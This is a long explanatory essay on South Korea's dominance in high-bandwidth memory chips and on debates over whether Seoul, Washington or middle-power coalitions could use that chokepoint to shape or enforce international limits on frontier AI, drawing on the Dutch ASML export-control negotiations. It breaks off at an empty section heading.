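# South Korea's memory chips and international limits on frontier AI

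## High-bandwidth memory, who makes it, and what a chokepoint is

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside a processor, so that data reaches the processor very fast. Every major designer of AI chips uses it. Three companies make nearly all of it: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, and the American firm Micron. In the second quarter of 2026, the two Korean firms earned a little over 80% of the world's HBM revenue.

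That concentration interests people who study how states might restrict AI. Developers need very large numbers of chips to train and run frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and governments can count or withhold chips more easily than they can control software. If two firms in one country supply most of a part that the leading AI chips cannot work without, that country's government, or another with power over the firms, might be able to bring about international limits on AI or help enforce them. How far this is true depends first on what the memory does, how hard it is to make, and how much of it comes from Korea.

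### Why a fast processor sits idle

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights are stored in memory, and each one has to move to the processor before the processor can use it. Processors have sped up much faster than memory has. In 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named the resulting obstacle the "memory wall". AI chips still often sit idle because of it, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary on American export controls.

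Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI accelerator, shows the size of the problem. An accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, usually a processor with several HBM stacks, and Nvidia is the largest designer of such chips. Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, which can deliver up to 22 terabytes a second. Rubin's peak arithmetic speed is 17.5 quadrillion operations a second in a format that uses one byte per number, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly*. At these peak rates, the processor must perform about 800 operations on every byte it receives to avoid waiting for data.

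Generating one word fragment for one user takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. If a model's weights filled Rubin's memory, reading them all once would take about 13 milliseconds, and the processor would spend roughly 0.25 per cent of that time on arithmetic. A processor ten times faster would not noticeably speed this up. Operators avoid much of this idle time by handling many requests together, so that each weight is used in many calculations each time it is read. Developers do the same in training with large batches of text. Even so, the memory's speed and capacity limit what the whole package can do.

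### How the stacks work

HBM is built from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. In an ordinary machine, the DRAM sits on separate chips and connects to the processor through fairly narrow channels on the circuit board. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry) and joins them with tiny vertical connections that run through the silicon. A base die at the bottom manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. A packaging plant then mounts several of these stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Because the wires are short and numerous, far more data can cross at once and each transfer uses less power.

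The delivery rate is the number of stacks times the connections per stack times the speed of each connection. HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. The MI455X accelerator from AMD, Nvidia's rival, carries twelve HBM4 stacks and so has 24,576 connections. The hardware site ServeTheHome reports a speed of roughly 7.6 gigabits a second per connection, which gives a total of 23.3 terabytes a second and matches AMD's published specification. AMD's previous accelerators had eight HBM3E stacks with slightly faster connections and reached only about 8 terabytes a second. The gain came from using more stacks with more connections in each, so each new accelerator tends to raise demand for memory as well as for processors.

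Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* describes Rubin's memory as eight stacks, each with twelve layers and 36 gigabytes. One Rubin package therefore holds 96 memory dies. Estimates of HBM supply are sometimes in stacks and sometimes in dies, and confusing the two causes an error of about a factor of ten.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Type of HBM | Capacity | Peak bandwidth | Source |
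|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | HBM4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Digital Citizen; Nvidia |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | HBM4 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | AMD |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | ServeTheHome; Jon Peddie Research |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | Mainly stockpiled Samsung HBM | – | Comparable to Nvidia's H100 of 2022 | AI Frontiers |

### Six generations, and the problem of yield

SK Hynix developed HBM with AMD, produced the first chip in December 2013 and began high-volume production in 2015 at Icheon, south-east of Seoul. The first product to use it was an AMD graphics chip for video games. Nvidia followed in 2016 with a data-centre chip, the Tesla P100. Later versions were HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E, which the industry counts as the fifth generation, and HBM4, the sixth. Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie,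 2026) reported that HBM3E still brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter.

Each generation is hard to make at a good yield, the share of finished units that work. Stacking compounds small failure rates. If a maker has to bond twelve layers and each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 89% of the stacks will work. At 95% per bond, only 54% will. A maker can test dies before stacking them and throw out the bad ones, but a failed joint near the top can ruin all the good dies beneath it.

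Samsung and SK Hynix took different approaches to HBM4. Samsung built its memory dies on a newer DRAM process than its competitors used, and made the base die in its own contract chip business. The newer process allows denser and more efficient memory, but a maker has more trouble reaching a stable yield on a process it has never run in volume, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Samsung succeeded, reaching a connection speed of 11.7 gigabits a second against a maximum of 9.6 for HBM3E. SK Hynix used the older process and still ran into trouble. The market researcher TrendForce reported in June 2026 that the company had difficulty aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Tall stacks also have trouble with heat, and by October SK Hynix was talking to suppliers about a cooler-running design, according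 to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 발열 잡는 'iHBM' 공급망 협의 착수…HBM 선두 수성 승부수*. China's memory makers are some generations behind, and if one fault can delay the company that has made HBM the longest by months, a newcomer should expect longer delays.

### How much of the market is Korean

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) has the most useful series. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier, the shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. SK Hynix has lost share to Samsung, but the two Korean firms' combined share held at 79% in each of the four quarters from mid-2025 to early 2026, then rose to about 82%. That combined share matters more to what Seoul could do than how the two firms split it.

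Figures for the third quarter are less settled. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics by province, that Samsung overtook SK Hynix with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. The estimate calls for caution because Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two firms were already almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint put SK Hynix's HBM business at one and a half times the size of Samsung's. The two methods therefore differ on the starting point as well as the change. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"*, reports a more modest statement by Samsung on 29 October that its HBM share appeared to have caught up with its share of all DRAM, which is about 38%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027.

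Writers often put Korea's share at 80%, which is right for recent revenue, and sometimes at 90%, which is probably out of date. Samsung's share was still 40% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the Counterpoint figures in Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market*, and Micron was a much smaller supplier before it reached a fifth of the market. Some other high figures measure more than Korea's share. The 97% that AI Frontiers gives is a share of HBM wafers, the silicon discs from which makers cut their dies, and it covers all three companies, including Micron, which is American. The claim that three firms make over 90% of the world's DRAM also includes Micron.

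A firm's shares of revenue, wafers and bits (units of storage) can also differ, because newer products earn more per bit and firms with poor yields use more wafers. So far the gap between revenue and volume has been small for HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 64% of revenue and, according to a Counterpoint figure it cites, 62% of shipments. For 2027, the bank UBS forecasts 41% of HBM bits for Samsung and 39% for SK Hynix, again a total of 80%. Korea's position is weaker in ordinary memory. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce figures for all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which give Samsung 37.8% and SK Hynix 28.7%, about two-thirds between them.

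### Where the plants stand

Some legal questions depend on a company's nationality and others on where its factories are. Samsung and SK Hynix are Korean and make their HBM largely in Korea. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, and SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. Because the work happens in a few known places, Bernstein could estimate the two firms' HBM sales from provincial export records. Most of the world's HBM therefore passes through Korean customs before it reaches an accelerator. It reaches AI developers indirectly. Malaysia took 22% of Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, and Bernstein thinks that much of this came from SK Hynix.

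Micron, by contrast, has its headquarters in Boise, Idaho, but makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That figure covers all of Micron's memory, not just HBM, but it still means the one non-Korean supplier is American mainly in ownership. Micron and SK Hynix both have new American plants under way or planned, but none of them changes the situation for 2026.

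### The shortage of 2026

Memory of every kind is scarce. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year before, according to Counterpoint figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Makers shipped only about 4% more bits in the quarter, and the rest of the increase came from higher prices. The contract price of one common memory chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Phone and computer makers have raised prices and sold fewer devices. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects that data centres will consume roughly 70% of the world's memory output this year.

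HBM contributes to the shortage because it is made in the same factories as ordinary DRAM and yields fewer bits per wafer. Micron said in 2024 that a bit of HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer as a bit of DDR5. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says roughly twice. TrendForce forecast in June 2026 that by the end of the year HBM would take 22% of the DRAM wafers at the three largest makers and supply 9% of the bits, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. The other 78% of wafers would yield 91% of the bits, so an HBM bit would need about 2.9 times as much wafer as any other DRAM bit, close to Micron's ratio. If the makers used all their DRAM wafers for ordinary DRAM, they would produce about 17% more bits in total.

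That loss is real, but it cannot account for a fivefold rise in revenue, and in late 2026 the strongest pressure seems to come from demand for conventional memory. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional memory grew faster. Counterpoint's explanation, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), is that AI agents need many more general-purpose processors than earlier AI services did. Cloud operators used to install four AI processors for each general-purpose one and now install two, and the general-purpose processors use ordinary DRAM. In October 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that HBM brought in an estimated 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue. Dividing Bernstein's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 by TrendForce's total for the company gives about 14%. The two figures come from different estimators,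 but the share clearly fell.

The reversal makes HBM less attractive to its makers. Counterpoint's research director put DRAM at about $2 a gigabit in late October, with HBM4 heading towards $4. If HBM4 sells for twice as much per bit but takes up nearly three times the wafer area, it earns less per wafer than ordinary memory. SK Hynix moved some capacity to conventional DRAM when its HBM4 was late. This suggests that while the shortage lasts, a Korean maker told to stop selling HBM to some customer could replace much of the lost revenue by selling other memory. It could not do so in a glut, and the memory business has had many gluts.

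The shortage will not ease soon. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to bring into operation, and Counterpoint expects the main new ones to start only in 2028. 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026) reports from Samsung's earnings call that the company has already sold all the HBM it can make in 2027. Samsung has also signed long-term supply agreements with ten customers and plans to commit 60–70% of its output through such agreements. Any government that wanted to redirect Korean memory in 2027 would therefore disrupt existing contracts.

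### Chokepoint, leverage and two kinds of restriction

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that buyers cannot easily replace, bypass or do without. CEPA calls Korean memory a chokepoint on the grounds that only three countries can make such chips. Having few suppliers is evidence of a chokepoint but not proof, since buyers might redesign their products or help a new supplier grow. On the evidence for 2026, HBM is a chokepoint in the short run, because no leading accelerator runs without it and Micron would have to multiply its output more than fivefold to fill the gap if Korean supply stopped. How long it would remain one is a separate question. HBM is also suited to controls because manufacturers make it separately from the processor and join the two only at the packaging stage. A state can therefore withhold the memory while processors continue to ship.

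Leverage is the ability to change another state's decision, and a country can control a chokepoint without having leverage. Samsung and SK Hynix are private companies that belong to chaebol, South Korea's large and usually family-controlled business groups. To turn their market share into leverage, the South Korean government would need the legal power to direct their sales. It would also have to be willing to bear the cost, which could be large because the two firms took in about $128 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 alone. And the other state would have to prefer giving way to going without the chips or retaliating.

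Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres used to train and run it. The term covers two very different policies, and people who discuss Korea's memory chips do not always make clear which one they mean. One is to deny chips to a particular country, as the United States did in December 2024 when it restricted sales of HBM to China. The other is to limit all developers, wherever they are, such as by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a single model or by agreeing to halt training above some level.

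Under denial, a supplier gives up one customer and keeps the rest, and in the existing case the American government is on the supplier's side. A limit on everyone would also have to bind American developers, who are the Korean firms' best customers through Nvidia and the cloud companies. Someone would also have to find out who holds the chips and what they are running on them, which an embargo cannot do. Evidence that memory controls have slowed China's chip production therefore bears directly on denial, but much less on whether Seoul, or anyone else, could use memory to obtain a limit on everyone.

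## The view that Korea can use its memory to shape limits on AI

The idea that South Korea could use its hold on memory chips to influence AI draws on the theory of weaponized interdependence. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman observed that the networks carrying the world's money, goods and information tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can learn about rivals by watching what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can also cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their opening example is the penalties the United States renewed after Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. Many fell on foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States, and they mattered because so much of world finance runs through the country. According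 to Drezner in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), control of a hub gives a state a bargaining advantage but doesn't guarantee that it will get its way.

To use its authority over a hub, a state needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. Farrell and Newman compared two networks centered on the United States. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, Washington and its allies could make the operator both hand over data and cut off a country. On the internet, Washington could get data from American companies but had no institutions for making them shut a country out. South Korea has jurisdiction over Samsung and SK Hynix, but it is less clear whether it has the right institutions.

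The theory also fits memory less well than it fits banking. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and cited only anecdotal support for it in supply chains. A bank that leaves the main messaging system loses touch with every other bank on it, so a rival system has little to offer until many banks join. A buyer of memory needs only one other supplier with a good enough product, and a competitor can eventually learn to make HBM. The older school that Farrell and Newman were arguing against, led by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected such an advantage to fade as others filled the gaps, and held that coercion hurts both sides when they depend on each other. The older school may be right about memory chips in the long run, but the case for Korean leverage is about the next few years.

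### Supply in exchange for access

Most writers who apply this reasoning to AI focus on middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. One of the boldest plans comes from a 2026 essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The essay predicts that American companies will build superintelligence in American data centres and that middle powers will fall far behind by default. But it argues that the United States cannot be sure of beating China without help, so countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should keep supplying the United States and insist on a "chips for frontier access" deal. Their companies could then buy the best models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get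 comparable access.

Middle powers would back the bargain by threatening to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The author concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider, but sees no other way to keep allies from being mere supplicants. The plan also includes kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington took away their access.

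Later in the plan, middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance. The author thinks Washington might refuse, and that a pause would only buy time anyway. Middle powers should also demand that developers build superintelligence to refuse to help any government crush them. Allies should press for all this early, because their bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

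The worry about access became much less speculative in June 2026, when an American export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

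The Forethought essay names South Korea but not memory. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI and middle powers, comes closer to this view. The published summary of a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, describes a plan for allied democracies to build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. Washington would probably try to stop them, for instance by blocking exports of Nvidia chips. The allies would then threaten to "throttle or divert" Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean HBM until Washington agreed to share.

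Leicht doubts that this will happen and does not propose the threat as a way to slow AI down. Leicht argues that a symmetric global slowdown would hurt the United States most, because its whole strategy is a bet on advanced AI, and would help China catch up. Leicht sees more promise in a narrow ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve themselves faster than governments can monitor.

Milder versions of this view involve no threat. Leicht's earlier *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* recommends becoming valuable at a bottleneck and using that position to bargain, though it gives the Netherlands and Taiwan as the obvious examples in the chip supply chain and lists South Korea under robotics. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries with a strong niche, such as the Netherlands with the chip-equipment maker ASML, to trade it for guaranteed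 long-term access to models or computing power.

Bargaining for access to frontier AI conflicts with bargaining for limits on it. Memory diverted from American to Chinese buyers would still go into AI chips, and a guaranteed share of frontier AI would give Korea a reason to want faster progress. To obtain a slowdown everywhere, Korea would have to withhold memory from both the United States and China until both accepted limits. That threat would be much less credible because Korea would have to give up sales rather than redirect them.

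### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

The people who do want supply controls to restrain AI start from a bleaker forecast. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what happens if AI takes over the main work of AI research. Whoever has the best system would then improve it fastest, and nobody could catch up. The paper predicts that such a race would end with one superpower permanently dominant, a war started by a power that sees itself losing, or humans losing control of the AI.

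A middle power might ally itself with one superpower and hope for good treatment. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and warns against it. For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. It would then have to respect its ally's sovereignty, and the ally could do nothing if it did not.

AI Scenarios lists South Korea, along with Taiwan and the Netherlands, among the states that could delay AI programmes by denying them supplies. It predicts that the superpowers will build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years", which counts against relying on Korea alone. But if the decisive period in AI lasts two or three years, a chokepoint that lasts four would cover it. This is probably the best argument that a temporary advantage in memory could have lasting effects. However, accelerators already in data centres would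 keep running, so a cut-off would slow the growth of computing power without reducing what developers have.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same authors, proposes a binding treaty among middle powers. Members would have to put comprehensive export controls on AI-relevant hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The treaty would set red lines for AI research, each with a penalty. As a country's research became more dangerous, members would move from stronger export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would work alongside a verification system, such as the one in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature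 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

Members would impose each penalty at the same time, which spreads any retaliation across the group. For South Korea, this is the main advantage over acting alone, since retaliation for a lone embargo would fall entirely on one country and two companies.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. South Korea has less than 2% of world GDP and less than 1% of world population, so the treaty could come into force without it. But South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, which the treaty's hardware controls would then not cover. By a rough count, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have over a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India,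 or several other populous countries, to join to meet the population threshold.

The authors hope that membership would spread because outsiders would lose more trade with each new member. Eventually each superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining. They acknowledge that this depends on timing. A government that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept huge temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even full isolation might not stop it. The hardware controls would therefore work best before most governments see a reason to adopt them.

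### Korea as a go-between

Korea might also influence the rules without withholding anything. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", middle powers with advanced technology and enough flexibility to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Nobody, including the developers, fully understands how a large AI model produces its outputs, and companies and governments have commercial and security reasons to keep secret what they do know. Tran argues that rival powers therefore cannot check each other's claims by looking inside the models, and have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. A state that both sides trust to run those procedures gains a say in the rules.

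In Tran's comparison, certification is mainly Singapore's strength. South Korea gets its influence from industry, and from being expensive for either power to alienate.

| State | Main source of influence | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Chips, especially memory | Delay commitments and keep ties with both powers | Waivers from US controls for Korean-owned plants in China |
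| Singapore | Data networks and trusted regulation | Work with different powers on different issues | A model framework for AI governance, first issued in 2019 |
| India | Standing in both US-led groups and the Global South | Change how others define the purpose of AI rules | Development and inclusion on the agenda of the 2023 G20 summit |

Korea has good reasons to delay. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States, so siding wholly with either would damage its trade or its security. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants. Tran reads this as bargaining power, because either Washington or Beijing would risk pushing Seoul towards the other if it pressed too hard.

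The waivers are weak evidence that Korea could shape limits on frontier AI. They exempted Korean factories from an American rule, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Persuading Washington to bind its own AI companies would be far harder than winning an exemption. Tran also avoids claiming that a central position in a network leads directly to leverage, or that the three states followed deliberate strategies. Hedging is also an odd method for a country that wants AI limits, because it works by avoiding the kind of commitment that limits require.

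Seoul may find it easier to bargain by offering cooperation than by threatening to withhold chips. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's technology without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. In principle, Seoul could ask for a say in rules for American developers in return for enforcing controls on China, without imposing an embargo on its own ally.

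Some supporters of middle-power cooperation reject coercion altogether. Brookings agrees that American technology depends on Korean HBM but says that such positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes that small groups of countries pool their strengths so that dependence is more evenly balanced. It recalls that Korea was itself a target in 2019, when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to the country. Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

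### The argument as five premises

None of these writers makes the complete case that Korea could use memory to obtain limits on AI. Leicht names the memory but wants access, while the authors of the coalition treaty want limits but write about hardware in general. Combined, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI needs HBM.
2. Other suppliers cannot soon replace Korea's share of it.
3. The South Korean government can lawfully withhold it.
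4. Withholding it would hurt others more than it would hurt Korea.
5. Seoul would want limits on AI in return.

If all five premises are true, Seoul could make a serious threat and would have a reason to make it. The threat could still fail, because a superpower that expects a decisive advantage from AI might refuse even if it suffered more than Korea. If Seoul wanted only access to frontier models, the premise about wanting limits would be unnecessary. If it acted as a broker, it would not need the legal power to stop shipments, as long as both sides found it useful.

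The main views of Korea's position differ on these premises. People who think Washington has the leverage doubt that Seoul could stop shipments against American wishes, or that it would be better off if it tried. Those in Seoul who want to use memory to gain access, investment and growth would not ask for limits on AI, since limits would shrink the market that makes the memory valuable. People on every side disagree about how long Korea's share will remain irreplaceable.

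## The view that Washington holds the lever

Some analysts accept that AI depends on Korean memory but think the resulting leverage belongs to the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix need American chipmaking tools and design software, and South Korea needs American protection, so on this view Seoul would fare worse in any confrontation. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, whose government negotiated with Washington from 2022 to 2024 over exports by the chip-equipment maker ASML. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan Rogers reconstructs the talks from interviews with senior former officials of both countries. Rogers helped set up the British government's AI Security Institute, according to the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26*.

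ASML builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. These machines produce EUV light by firing a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second, heating the tin to 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors have to guide it through a vacuum. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Its only competitor in immersion machines is Nikon of Japan.

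Rogers treats ASML as a "most likely" case. If any middle power's chokepoint gives it leverage over a superpower, ASML should, so its failure to do so would be evidence against the leverage of weaker chokepoints too. However, the talks concerned DUV machines, a market ASML dominates but does not monopolize. The Dutch would have had to bring EUV machines into the dispute to use their strongest leverage.

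### The negotiation over ASML's machines

According to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026), the Netherlands stopped ASML from sending EUV machines to China in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and then pressed its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, responded in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too."

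President Biden raised the DUV machines with Rutte in January 2023, and later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal, which the governments did not publish. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* warned that some of the Dutch changes might never become public, because the Dutch government could start refusing licences it had previously judged case by case.

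The Dutch controls followed in June 2023 and covered ASML's most precise immersion machines. But in September the Dutch government issued new licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

American officials were angry when they found out. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the models. The United States had meanwhile extended its own jurisdiction. Its export rules normally cover a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 it cut that share to zero for some less precise immersion machines bound for advanced chip production, so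 any American content brought them under the rules.

The Dutch adopted the same technical threshold in September 2024, which ended the American claim over those machines. In December the United States went further, using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries. The table gives the earlier steps as Rogers reports them. Overlay is a machine's error in aligning one layer of circuitry with the layer below, so a lower figure is better.

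| Date | Government | Immersion machines covered | Models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm, for advanced chip production | NXT:1970i, 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i, 1980i |

### Did ASML give the Dutch any leverage?

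Some of this history looks like successful Dutch bargaining. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, Lam Research most of all, and the Commerce official Alan Estevez called them a "down payment" that showed allies the United States had "skin in the game". The Dutch took about five months to turn the deal into controls, and ASML sold heavily to China for several months after that. Even the American claim of jurisdiction was useful to the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act.

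Rogers thinks these gains were mostly illusory. Washington would not have restricted its own firms unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The delay was part of a timetable the two governments had agreed in advance. The generous licences ended soon after American officials learned of them. One former American official recalled that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

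The former officials also regarded the foreign direct product rule as easy to apply, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They said Washington had not used it from the start mainly because the Biden administration was committed to its alliances. Some also worried that foreign companies would respond by designing American components out of their products. None of the former American officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait. In hindsight, several officials thought they should have pushed harder or moved faster.

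That finding is the core of the case for American leverage. It is strong evidence that holding a chokepoint does not by itself make a superpower cautious, but weaker evidence about what an explicit threat would do. One interviewee found it hard to imagine the Dutch retaliating and doubted that they would win if they did. Another said that using ASML as a weapon would require a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had not shown. Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence believe that governments' survival is at stake, and a government that agreed might accept more risk than one protecting a company's sales to China.

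Former officials may also remember having more control than they did. Rogers spent only a few weeks on the research, covers a single negotiation and does not say how many people took part. The piece previews a longer paper, which does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

Later events fit the same pattern. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". In late November the trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026,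 *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). But Casteels points out that the Dutch government responded to the bill by sending a trade delegation to lobby against it, and did not apply pressure of its own.

Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues the contrary view that if the Dutch relaxed their controls, or even hinted that their cooperation was conditional, China would gain breathing space and the balance of leverage would shift "overnight". This is fair about what Washington wants from the Dutch, but it leaves out the American response of October 2023, when Washington claimed jurisdiction over machines that Dutch rules did not cover.

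American control has been far from complete, though. Washington has generally obtained the rules it asked for, but it has had to ask repeatedly, and the rules left many sales legal. Largely for that reason, China still bought 70% of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024. In April 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was still asking the State Department to press the Dutch over a "major loophole", according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

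### Structural power

Rogers explains the result with an idea from Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. In 1988 Strange defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". A state with this power shapes the framework in which other states and companies deal with each other, so it often gets its way without making a threat. One part of structural power is power over production, the ability to decide what gets made, by whom and how. Strange thought that information-rich occupations gave more of this power than others, because they determine what manufacturers further along the production chain can make.

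Rogers argues that the United States has structural power in the chip industry because it dominates chip design and still takes part in nearly every other stage. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary in San José makes tools for finding defects. American designers use American software to design the chips inside the machines. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, they would hurt the United States, but Washington could shut down ASML's production in return and then retaliate through finance or defence. Rogers calls the likely outcome "mutually assured destruction at best".

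Owning a chokepoint may even attract pressure. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj argues that having ASML has left the Dutch "more pushed around, not less", since most decisions about its exports began with American demands. In a Leiden University thesis, van Veen similarly proposes that a critical node like ASML adds to a small state's own resources but reduces the power it draws from acting with others. Washington has taken a close interest in the Korean memory firms' profits as well as their exports. In *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*, Lee (2026) cites an industry source who said in July that the United States wanted a share of the two firms' earnings from the AI boom.

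If this account is right, Korean memory could help enforce limits on AI that Washington supports, much as Dutch machines help enforce American limits on China. An American president who wanted a worldwide cap on training could use control over the chip supply chain to make Korean firms comply. Seoul could not use the same memory to impose a cap on an unwilling Washington. It would have to make the United States change its own policy, which would be harder than resisting an American demand, as the Dutch tried to do.

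*Network and Structural Power* (Drezner 2026) finds that the United States still has more structural power than any other country but is weakening it through overuse. Allies accept dependence on American finance and technology when the benefits are large and coercion is rare. As Washington coerces them more often and for more purposes, they have more reason to look elsewhere, and rivals are building alternatives. The erosion is slow, and the move away from the dollar remains marginal after two decades in which Washington increasingly used the currency as a weapon. A Korean government that needed leverage over AI in the next few years could not count on this trend.

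### Korea and the three conditions

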